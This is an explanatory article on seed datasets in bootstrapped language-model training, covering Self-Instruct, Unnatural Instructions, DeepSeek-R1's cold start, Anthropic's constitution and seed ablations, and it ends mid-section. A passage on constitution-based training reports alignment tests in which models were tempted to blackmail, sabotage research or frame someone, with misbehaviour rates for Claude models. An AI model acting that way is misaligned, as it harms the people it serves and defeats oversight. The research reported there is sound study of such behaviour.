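# Seed datasets for bootstrapped training: who writes them, how they are reviewed and documented, and how much they matter

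## What a seed dataset is and how it enters training

A seed dataset is a small set of examples from which the developers of a language model generate a much larger training set. It can hold anything from a handful of examples to a few thousand. People usually write or select the seeds. A model, called the generator, then produces many more examples of the same kind, and the enlarged set trains either the generator itself or some other model. Training that works this way is bootstrapped training, and examples that a model wrote are synthetic data. (The random seed of computing, a number that starts a random number generator, is a different thing.)

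*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data, once a niche technique, as a core component of how developers align models and teach them to reason. Synthetic data can start from seed tasks, teacher models or unlabelled text, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (2026). The literature review in *QueST* (2025), a paper on generating difficult problems, reports that most earlier work used a model to enlarge a small seed set. A few methods try to do without seeds. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), for example, aims to use no initial data and relies on majority votes among a model's own answers where no outside check exists.

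### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, usually in three stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at doing what a user asks. *Self-Instruct* (2023) reports that GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, mostly responded to plain instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where an answer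 should end.

Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into something more useful by showing it example prompts with the answers it should give. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to each token of the example answer. The model learns to imitate, and nothing in the formula separates a good habit in the examples from a bad one.

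In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and something scores them: a program that compares the result with a known solution, or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek's version samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

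where r is that answer's own score. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the weights shift accordingly. If all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the correctness score gives the model nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model can already do when it starts, which gives developers a reason to fine-tune it on some examples first.

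### Why developers generate data

Fine-tuning needs instructions with good answers, and reinforcement learning needs problems and scores. The web has little of this in the right form. People can write it, but that is slow and expensive. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of synthetic data after pretraining to these cases, where a developer wants a lot of narrowly targeted material. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement (a decision about which answer is better) at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. The same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. Writing a full answer takes a person longer than making a judgement, so the price gap for written answers is presumably at least as wide.

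Human-written instructions can be narrow as well as expensive. Researchers tend to write tasks that their field already studies, so *Self-Instruct* presents generation as a way to get both variety and volume. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) makes a similar complaint about crowd workers, who typically fall back on predictable patterns when a job calls for creativity.

A more ambitious argument is that human teaching limits what a model can learn. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, suggest that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches human level in some domain, and they envision systems that gather data and train themselves after people start them off. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that human-written reasoning slows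 scaling and restricts a model to human ways of solving problems. If human examples limit a model that imitates them directly, a human-written seed set may also pass some of those limits on to the data and models derived from it.

Much generated data can be wrong. One of the *Self-Instruct* researchers checked 200 generated examples and found 54% valid in every part. Honovich and colleagues found 56.5% of a sample of 200 correct. Fine-tuning on the *Self-Instruct* data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers. Both samples came from older models. Lambert dates reliable generation to GPT-4-class models, so error rates are probably much lower now. He also thinks people remain essential for establishing correct answers, for guiding training and for problems at the edge of what models can do. If so, generation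 has moved human effort to a few parts of the process, often including the seed set.

### One small example

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about journey times. A teacher writes twenty examples, each with a question, a few lines of working and an answer. In one, a train leaves at 09:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and the working shows that it arrives at 12:15. These twenty examples are the seed dataset.

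The developer copies three of them into a prompt, the text that a model receives as input, and asks the generator for a fourth. The generator returns a new question about a bus that leaves at 22:50 and takes 1 hour 45 minutes. The developer repeats this with other groups of three until there are ten thousand questions.

The generator then answers the questions, writing eight answers to the one about the bus. A short program calculates that the bus arrives at 00:35, and the developer keeps only the three answers that match. Generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a check is called rejection sampling. The program compares only the final time, so an answer that reaches the right time through faulty working also passes.

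The developer could instead have fine-tuned the model on the teacher's examples and then started reinforcement learning with the same program as the scorer. The model would then begin its rollouts in something like the teacher's style, with the working laid out line by line, and reinforcement learning would build on that. A small dataset used for fine-tuning just before reinforcement learning is called cold-start data. Twenty examples would be very few, since real sets run to thousands.

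### Seeds in a prompt and seeds in the weights

The journey example contains both of the main routes by which seeds act. Seeds in a prompt don't change the generator's weights. They influence the generator only while they are in the prompt, and they reach the model in training through the examples that the generator writes. That model can be different from the generator. Honovich and colleagues showed three numbered examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had it write the fourth, and used the results to fine-tune T5, an older and smaller model. They filtered out any generated example that repeated one from the prompt. In *Self-Instruct*, by contrast, GPT-3 wrote new tasks after seeing a few existing ones, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. Instead of asking for new examples in the style of the seeds, some developers have a model rewrite each seed into a harder version,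 a variant that *QueST* also lists.

Fine-tuning on the seeds changes the model's weights, so the seeds affect its outputs even when they are not in the prompt. DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first collected thousands of cold-start examples written in a conversational style. These examples were also meant to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning, according to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

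After reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect a large number of the model's answers. According to the preprint, it then fine-tuned the original base model on these answers and other data, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore did not carry forward the weights that the cold-start examples had directly changed, so any influence those examples had on the final model had to come largely through generated text.

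The routes can also be combined. A model generated some of DeepSeek's cold-start examples from a smaller seed set. Annotators rewrote a number of reasoning traces, and the model, given these in its prompt, rewrote more in the same style.

### Written principles

Developers can also start from a description of good answers instead of sample answers. The teacher in the journey example might write, "Give the time on the 24-hour clock, and say so if the arrival falls on the next day." A generator can apply that instruction to any number of questions.

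Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a bootstrapped method for training a harmless assistant, in which a list of principles replaced human labels of harmful outputs. Lambert describes two kinds of data it produces. For the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle from the list and revises it, perhaps several times, and the final version becomes fine-tuning data. For the second, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

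The list has since grown into a long document. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said Claude uses it to generate many kinds of synthetic data, including conversations, responses and rankings of responses. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such pipeline in *Teaching Claude Why*. They split the constitution into sections and used these to prompt Claude for scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted and improved the user's message, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply using the relevant section of the constitution.

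A constitution plays a similar role to a seed dataset, because it is a short text that people control and that shapes a large amount of machine-generated text. It is not strictly a seed dataset, since it need not contain any examples.

### How far a few examples stretch

Three well-documented cases give an idea of the proportions.

| Source | Starting set | Later training data | How one led to the other |
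|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct* | 175 tasks | 52,445 instructions, with 82,439 worked instances | Seeds in a prompt |
| Honovich and colleagues | 15 examples | 64,000 examples, then 240,670 after rephrasing | Seeds in a prompt |
| Guo and colleagues (DeepSeek-R1) | Thousands of cold-start examples | 804,745 examples | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, plus data from elsewhere |

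*Self-Instruct* generated about 300 instructions for every seed. *Unnatural Instructions* used a set of fifteen seeds, which the researchers estimate takes about an hour to produce. It generated more than 4,000 training examples per seed, or about 16,000 after a model reworded the instructions. The 16,000 figure slightly overstates the seeds' contribution, because the prompts that asked for rewording contained further examples of their own.

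No such ratio makes sense for DeepSeek-R1, because the set of 804,745 entries did not come from the cold-start examples alone. About 600,000 of the entries are reasoning problems, which DeepSeek gathered separately, with answers that passed rejection sampling. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek reused part of them from an earlier model's fine-tuning data. In the preprint, DeepSeek nonetheless calls both fine-tuning stages, including the large one, "the seed" for the model's capabilities, although the word usually refers only to the small set at the start.

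How much care a seed set deserves also depends on who writes the seeds, how they are checked and what record of them is kept, none of which can be inferred from the proportions. The writer need not be a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a strategy in which a model drafts the seed text and human raters edit it. The record could be a datasheet, a structured document that answers set questions about why and how a dataset was made, or a provenance record, which links each generated example to the seeds, prompt and generator that produced it.

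It is unclear how much the results depend on the seeds. A generator that turns twenty questions about trains into ten thousand about journeys must draw most of the content from its own pretraining. Perhaps the seeds fix little besides the format, in which case a hastily written set does little harm. But if the teacher never wrote a question about a journey that runs past midnight, the ten thousand generated questions may hardly contain one either, and a developer who looks only at the size of the generated set would have no reason to notice.

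## Who writes the seed examples

People who write real seed sets have habits and blind spots, like the teacher in the journey example. They include researchers, annotators and volunteers, such as those at InstructLab, an open-source project that invites the public to contribute seeds. Increasingly, models write the seeds instead. Many recent seed sets have several authors, because one party can supply the problems, another the solutions and a third the style.

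### Researchers and their labmates

For *Self-Instruct*, the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks at the start of the project, without consulting existing datasets or the tasks they later used for testing. They aimed for diverse and interesting uses of a language model. Each task has one instruction and one worked example. In 25 of the tasks, the answer comes from a short list of options, such as "positive" or "negative".

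The researchers wanted varied seeds because a generator whose prompt includes a coding task is more likely to produce coding tasks, and the sample code gives it an example of a good answer. They inferred that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse and better data. They presented this as the reasoning behind their design, not as a measured result.

*Self-Instruct* reproduces some of its seeds in an appendix, and a reader can guess a fair amount about who wrote them. One task is to convert 85 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another is to decide whether the speaker of a political opinion is a Democrat or a Republican, with healthcare for all as the Democratic example and lower taxes as the Republican one. Others concern a person's SSN (the US Social Security number), hate speech on Reddit, and whether the US housing market will crash. In a sentence given for rephrasing, "we" ran an experiment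 last week and found that a language model can improve itself, which is roughly the paper's own finding. All of these seeds are in English, which is no great fault in a research project, but a lab in Osaka or Nairobi would presumably have written different ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this reaches the generated data, because the generator also has biases. The researchers worried that their method might amplify social stereotypes, and they did see some unbalanced output. For example, when they prompted GPT-3 for sentences to test a grammar checker, it produced mostly grammatical ones. They attributed such imbalances to the model's prior biases and not to the seeds.

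The same group also helped evaluate the models. Some of the researchers wrote a second test of 252 everyday instructions, and two of them graded the models' answers. To check for overlap, they matched each seed with the most similar test instruction and scored the pair on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34 for their own test and 0.21 for an outside benchmark. Part of the gap may be because their test and seeds both concern practical uses, while the benchmark consists of research tasks. Even so, a test written by the people who wrote the seeds is a poor way to find the kinds of task they overlooked.

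Researchers can also borrow seeds. According to *Self-Instruct*, Honovich and colleagues took theirs from Super-NaturalInstructions, an outside benchmark, and got a different mix of generated tasks as a result. The benchmark's tasks lean towards classification, and most began as research problems. Borrowed seeds therefore reflect the interests of earlier authors, whom the borrower may know little about.

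### DeepSeek-R1's cold start

DeepSeek-R1's annotators edited reasoning that a model had already written. DeepSeek describes the process in the supplement to its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek first gathered thousands of reasoning problems and had DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the earlier model with the hard-to-read output, attempt each one several times. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1.0, which it considered relatively high and which gives varied attempts at the same problem. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At 1.0 the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and at lower values it picks the most probable tokens more often.

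A filter then kept the attempts with a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, DeepSeek used SymPy, a program that can check whether two differently written expressions are equal. Other rules removed attempts that were repetitive or mixed languages.

Human annotators next converted reasoning traces into a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put the edited traces into a prompt as examples, and a model rewrote more traces in a similar style. People then checked all of the model's rewrites.

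To polish the text, DeepSeek also instructed its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the thinking into the language of the question. In another prompt, it asked for a solution for the user to read after the thinking, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had supplied only a bare answer. DeepSeek-V3 had to write out the key steps without adding any that were missing from the trace, and it had to avoid colloquial language. The finished examples therefore combine chatty thinking with a fairly formal solution.

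DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These competition websites do not publish their original test cases, so DeepSeek used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

Very easy questions were handled separately to keep the answers short. DeepSeek-V3 received two worked sums, 5 + 4 and 1 + 2, as examples and answered other simple questions in the same manner. The two sums therefore served as a very small seed set for this part of the larger one.

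DeepSeek says the motivation for all this was "primarily product-driven", because users tend to find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek also preferred traces that start by making sense of the problem and later reflect on the work and verify it. A mathematics example in this style, from the large fine-tuning set that came afterwards, opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and soon continues with "Hmm, okay, let me break this down."

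DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says the vivid reasoning mostly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. The model learned partly from examples that people had edited to sound like someone thinking aloud, so a "Hmm" in its thinking may not indicate doubt.

The division of labour makes some sense given DeepSeek's view that human-written reasoning limits a model. According to the supplement, answers written by people also often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either. DeepSeek therefore took the content of the reasoning from the model and the style from people. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the rewriting lost any of that content.

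DeepSeek published several of the prompts it gave its models for the cold start, but not the instructions it gave its annotators. It does not report how many annotators there were, who they were, which languages they spoke, or whether they were employees or contractors. It also does not report how many traces they rewrote by hand or how many the final check rejected. DeepSeek does state that it preferred "I" to "we", but readers cannot tell whether a phrase like "let me break this down" came from a written rule, the annotators' own way of talking, or the model.

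### Models as authors

Once good reasoning models were available, developers could have a model write the traces instead of annotators. *SciReasoner* (2025), a well-documented case, describes a model for chemistry, biology and materials science. Its cold-start data was written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

For each type of task, the developers wanted 500 correctly answered questions with the reasoning attached. They drew 6,000 questions at random, had the model answer them and kept the correct ones. If that produced fewer than 500, they estimated how many more questions they needed:

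extra questions = (500 − S) / p,

where S is the number of correct answers so far and p is the share of questions that the model has answered correctly. With 120 correct answers out of 6,000, p is 2%, and the developers would need about 19,000 more questions. They stopped at 50,000 questions per task and kept whatever they had by then.

With attempts capped at 50,000, a model that is right less than 1% of the time on a task cannot be expected to reach 500 correct answers. At 0.5% it would end up with about 250. The seed set therefore has the fewest examples for the tasks the model is worst at, and within each task it favours the questions the model happened to get right. A chemist writing examples by hand could concentrate on the difficult questions, although that would take much longer.

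The grading also had limits. The developers compared numbers and fixed strings with a known answer. For free-form answers, such as descriptions of proteins, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether two texts meant the same thing. That model was already old by 2025, and a specialist might well have disagreed with some of its grades.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a cold start in which people wrote instructions instead of examples. DeepSeek had training data in which a model reasoned without tools or used tools without reasoning, but it wanted a model that did both together. It therefore wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, and relied on the model to follow it.

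The published example is for a programming problem. Its prompt allows the model to run Python code up to 20 times while thinking. The instructions are to start using code early, prefer running code to reasoning in words, keep the reasoning succinct, and leave tools out of the final solution. Each of these rules reflects a decision about how a good solver works. DeepSeek concedes that the resulting behaviour may not be robust and that the model produces the desired output only occasionally. Occasional success can be enough for reinforcement learning, because training can reinforce a single successful answer in a group.

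Another option is distillation, or training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, had Claude write the small priming sets for their experiments on reasoning habits. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a team at the e-commerce company Shopee reports using DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, for its cold start. The team collected questions on mathematics, programming, shopping, dialogue and several languages from outside sources, then removed duplicates, questions that overlapped with its tests, and harmful content.

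No existing model could reason at length about e-commerce, so Shopee had nothing to distil from on the subject it cared about most, and it could not afford to train such a model. Instead, it merged the weights of its newly trained reasoning model with those of an older in-house model that was good at e-commerce. Shopping experts hired to write seeds might not have produced the long reasoning traces the model needed.

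The form of a model's reasoning can also be easier to copy than its substance. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes fine-tuning small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on reasoning traces about scientific argumentation distilled from another model. The fine-tuned models learned to lay out their reasoning properly, but supervised training alone tended to produce "reasoning mimicry", chains of reasoning that look right but are shallow. The use of a model to write the traces may not be the cause. Supervised fine-tuning rewards imitation whoever the author is, and models this small might have imitated a human expert just as superficially.

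For some newer models, the cold start may mainly have to supply format. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), a later SciReasoner paper, starts from Qwen3, which can already switch between thinking at length and answering directly. The SciReasoner developers describe the cold start as a light intervention that re-establishes this format, which Qwen3's developers originally created.

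These borrowings make it hard to say who wrote a seed set. Shopee's cold start and SciReasoner's both draw on models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, so the preferences of DeepSeek's annotators may have had some influence on a shopping assistant and a chemistry model. DeepSeek, in turn, says that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

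### The choices that remain with people

Even when a model writes every word of a seed set, people choose the questions. Because DeepSeek chose Codeforces and AtCoder, competition puzzles, a particular kind of programming, dominated that part of its data. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how the developers of a 35-billion-parameter research agent had strong reasoning models write solutions to curated science questions. They wanted traces that break a problem into parts, state the physical assumptions, keep units consistent and check the final answer.

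People also choose the filters, and a filter can exclude a whole kind of work. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning problems for DeepSeek-R1 because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. A cold start that keeps only traces with a correct final answer similarly tends to exclude questions that don't have one. Computer-checked proofs now ease this problem for mathematics, but it remains for essays and advice.

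Developers have the most freedom in choosing a style, because no answer key settles it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists DeepSeek's requirements for the model's thinking on writing, translation and other tasks outside formal reasoning: short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. The thinking was also supposed to begin with who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't mentioned. SciReasoner's developers focused instead on when the model should think at all. They sorted their tasks into "thinking" and "instant" ones and gave worked reasoning only to the first group. Mixing both kinds of answer within one task worked less well, apparently because it gave the model inconsistent signals about when to elaborate.

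### Anthropic's constitution as seed text

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes who wrote Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on concentrations of power. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on what kind of entity Claude is. The acknowledgements also list dozens of colleagues and sixteen outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, a priest and a bishop.

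The constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. They gave feedback on drafts and wrote first versions of many passages, which the human authors then revised. Text that began with a model therefore helps to train later models. The acknowledgements do not identify these passages, so a reader cannot compare them with the rest.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages in Claude. They also think that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure. They wrote the document mainly for Claude and favoured precision over accessibility. They use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude to reason with human concepts, having learned from so much human text.

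They also knew that they were writing training material. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the document, Anthropic says that the text has to be both a statement of ideals and a useful artefact for training, and that this affected the writing. The *Self-Instruct* researchers were in a similar position when they chose coding tasks to elicit more coding tasks.

There is some evidence that written guidance of this kind makes a difference. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional scenarios that tempt them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

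They then added a short paragraph to the system prompt while generating the training answers, and removed it before training. The best version, fewer than a hundred words long, described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. Training on those answers reduced the rate to about 3%. Adding the paragraph had a larger effect than training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour without it. The AI resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the second set it was more likely to reason about its ethics and values.

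The constitution was used to make a different dataset, the conversations about difficult problems in which Claude rewrites its reply to fit the relevant section. Training on the full dataset reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude improves the user's question, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, close to the rate before training.

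This is strong evidence that the rewriting step matters, but weaker evidence that the constitution's wording does. Skipping the step removes both the constitution's text and a round of revision, and either could account for some of the difference. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the rewrite and giving Claude a different document.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the dataset because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to train away.

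## Seeds used as examples in a prompt

Experiments since 2022 suggest that generators closely copy the form of the seeds in their prompts but follow their subject matter only loosely. Replacing one reasonable set with another usually changes a trained model's benchmark scores by a point or two. The main exception is a set of three examples that lowered scores by about five points, apparently because of a gap in one field.

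### The generation loop

*Self-Instruct* supplied the basic procedure, and later systems still reuse parts of it. The method keeps a pool of tasks that starts with only the 175 human-written seeds. It then repeats five steps.

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8, without their answers, and ends the prompt at "Task 9:". GPT-3 carries on the list.
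2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one whose answer comes from a short list of options. The prompt for this step shows 31 seed instructions with a verdict for each, 12 of them "yes" and 19 "no".
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it chooses the answer first and writes an input to match. Without this reversal it tends to favour one answer, as it did with the grammatical sentences mentioned earlier.
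4. A filter removes instructions that closely resemble existing ones, that are too long or too short, or that mention things GPT-3 could not handle, such as images. It also removes answers that only repeat the input.
5. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the program can draw them for the two generated places in later prompts.

The main test for resemblance is ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word sequences. Its usual form is

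ROUGE-L = 2k / (m + n),

where m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words, and k is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. A new instruction must score below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "Sort the given list in ascending order". The same sentence with "descending" shares six of its seven words, scores 12/14, or 0.86, and fails, although it is a different task. "Arrange these numbers from smallest to largest" scores 0 and passes, although it is nearly the same task. The filter is better at preventing repeated wording than repeated ideas.

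### How often each seed appears

Each prompt in the first step includes six of the 175 seeds, so any one seed appears in about 3.4% of the prompts, or about 343 times in 10,000 prompts. Because the seeds are sampled at random, nearly all of them would appear between 290 and 400 times. The researchers had GPT-3 stop when it reached a sixteenth task, so one prompt could yield at most seven new instructions. More than 52,000 instructions survived the filter, so the real run probably needed at least 7,500 prompts.

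The six reserved places keep the human-written tasks influential as the pool grows. If the program drew all eight instructions at random from a pool with 50,000 generated tasks, a human-written one would appear in only about one in 36 prompts.

The later steps use the seeds much less evenly. *Self-Instruct* uses a fixed prompt to generate answers, and the published version for non-classification tasks contains six seeds with their answers. The final dataset has 40,861 non-classification instructions, so GPT-3 must have received those six seeds at least that many times. The task in one of them is to extract the names of countries from a passage about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*, but the answer wrongly includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese". It is unclear whether this mistake did any harm, but someone with only an hour to check the seeds should start with these six.

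How often each seed appears in prompts varies greatly between projects. Honovich and colleagues had five fixed sets of three seeds, so each seed appeared in about a fifth of the prompts if they used the sets equally. *Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024) kept the arrangement of six seeds and two generated tasks but drew the six from a pool of 52,000, so each seed would appear about once in 10,000 prompts. A mistake in one seed would therefore hardly matter in *Montessori-Instruct*, but could affect more than 10,000 generated examples in Honovich and colleagues' dataset.

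### Five sets of three examples

Honovich and colleagues had separate seed sets, so they could compare them in a seed ablation, an experiment that changes the seeds, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. Their 2022 ablation is still one of the clearest of its kind.

The researchers had text-davinci-002 generate 2,000 examples from each set of seeds. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on each batch three times and tested it on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the benchmark that had supplied the seeds. The average score, which measures overlap with reference answers, was between 46.0 and 46.9 for four of the sets and 41.9 for the fifth.

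Each example has a field for constraints on the answer, such as "one of the following characters: A, B, C, D", or "None" if there are none. Only one of the three examples in the weak set had a constraint, while at least two did in every other set. Of the 2,000 examples generated from the weak set, 1,376 (69%) had no constraint, close to the two-thirds in the prompt. For the other sets, the number ranged from 28 to 880.

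Honovich and colleagues print one of their prompts in full, and it must be the weak set because it has only one stated constraint. The first example is a multiple-choice science question with its constraint filled in. The second is a request to turn a negative review into a positive one, which needs no constraint. The third is to decide whether two lines of conversation follow one another. Its instruction restricts the answer to "True" or "False", but its constraints field contains "None". If someone had filled in that field, the set would have had two stated constraints, like the others.

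Two further experiments help to explain why the constraints field matters. The generator writes each answer in a separate step, with the constraints in its prompt, and the researchers suspected that the constraints steer it towards the right format. Without them, it might write a whole sentence where the task needs one word, and T5 would then learn to do the same. When the researchers hid the constraints during the answering step, the score fell from 46.9 to 43.9. When they removed the field from the whole process, it fell to 41.7, almost exactly the score of the weak set. This match suggests that the constraints explain much of the difference between the sets, though the sets also differed in subject matter.

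The generated examples followed the seeds much less closely in content than in layout. In a sample of 200 from the main dataset, Honovich and colleagues counted 117 different kinds of task, 85 of which appeared only once. The inputs were also less similar to one another than those in the human-written benchmark. Evidently, a generator can copy its layout from three examples while drawing most of its content from pretraining.

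Combining the sets removed most of the risk. A mixture with 400 examples from each of the five sets scored 46.1, about the same as a good set alone, although a fifth of it came from the weak set. A developer who can't tell which seeds are faulty can therefore partly protect against them by rotating several groups.

The score ranged from 46.9 to 48.7 depending on the wording around the seeds, a wider spread than the gap between any two of the four good sets. The choice of generator had a much larger effect. The score was 44.2 when the original GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers. It was 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote both, mainly because GPT-3 often began an answer correctly and then did not stop.

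### The number of seeds

Later experiments have varied the number of examples in a seed set and the examples' subjects, difficulty and format. Often two of these change at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

*DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of how much the number of seeds matters. The system rewrites existing training data instead of inventing new tasks, and it uses the seeds to specify what the rewritten data should look like. A model compares the seeds with some of the raw data and writes a profile of a good example. The system then assembles a series of processing steps, tries them on a small sample, compares the results with the seeds and revises the steps.

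The researchers normally used 20 seeds. They tried three different sets of 20 and one set of 5, each time fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 prepared examples. As a baseline, they trained the same model on 5,000 unprocessed examples.

| Benchmark | Unprocessed data | 20 seeds (three sets) | 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 39.4 | 51.9 to 52.5 | 51.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 86.2 | 98.1 to 98.5 | 98.0 |
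| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 87.2 | 91.9 to 92.2 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.4 | 89.2 to 89.5 | 89.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 52.3 | 66.1 to 67.7 | 65.0 |
| Spider (database queries) | 61.9 | 71.5 to 72.8 | 72.5 |
| BIRD (harder database queries) | 43.2 | 52.4 to 53.1 | 51.7 |

With five seeds, the average score is 1.1 points lower than with the main set of 20, and the system keeps almost nine-tenths of its improvement over unprocessed data. The loss is small but probably real, since the five-seed score is lower than all three 20-seed scores on six of the seven benchmarks. Writing fifteen more examples seems worthwhile if it takes an afternoon, but it would be harder to justify if each one needed a specialist.

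Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built *OpenCodeInstruct*, a much larger dataset of five million programming exercises, from seed collections far bigger than most. In one experiment, they compared 2.5 million exercises generated from roughly 2,000 LeetCode problems with 2.5 million generated from TACO, a collection of 25,443 competition problems. The larger seed set raised the average score on four programming benchmarks from 68.1 to 70.0 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 78.3 to 79.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

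Ahmad and colleagues call these gains substantial, which seems generous. HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, has only 164 problems, and the larger set helped Llama solve three more. The cause is also uncertain, because the larger set was probably more varied too. The smaller set came from one website, while TACO draws on ten.

Results from a third collection make the number of seeds look even less important. It contained 1.43 million general programming tasks, which a model had written after reading real Python functions. It was 56 times the size of TACO, yet the average scores were almost the same, at 69.6 for Llama and 79.9 for Qwen. Using both collections gave better results than using either alone, but the combined dataset was twice as large, and the researchers' scores generally rose with the amount of data.

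### Coverage

*Self-Instruct* used varied seeds on the assumption that greater variety produces better data. This is plausible, but attempts to demonstrate it have had mixed results.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared random seeds with seeds chosen for variety in back-translation, where a model learns from seed pairs to write the question that fits a given answer, then writes questions for a large stock of unpaired text. These seeds train a model instead of appearing in a prompt, but choosing them is a similar problem. The researchers kept 5%, 10% or 20% of the pairs in each of five datasets as seeds. They picked the seeds either at random or, to represent the full range of each dataset, from clusters of pairs with similar meanings.

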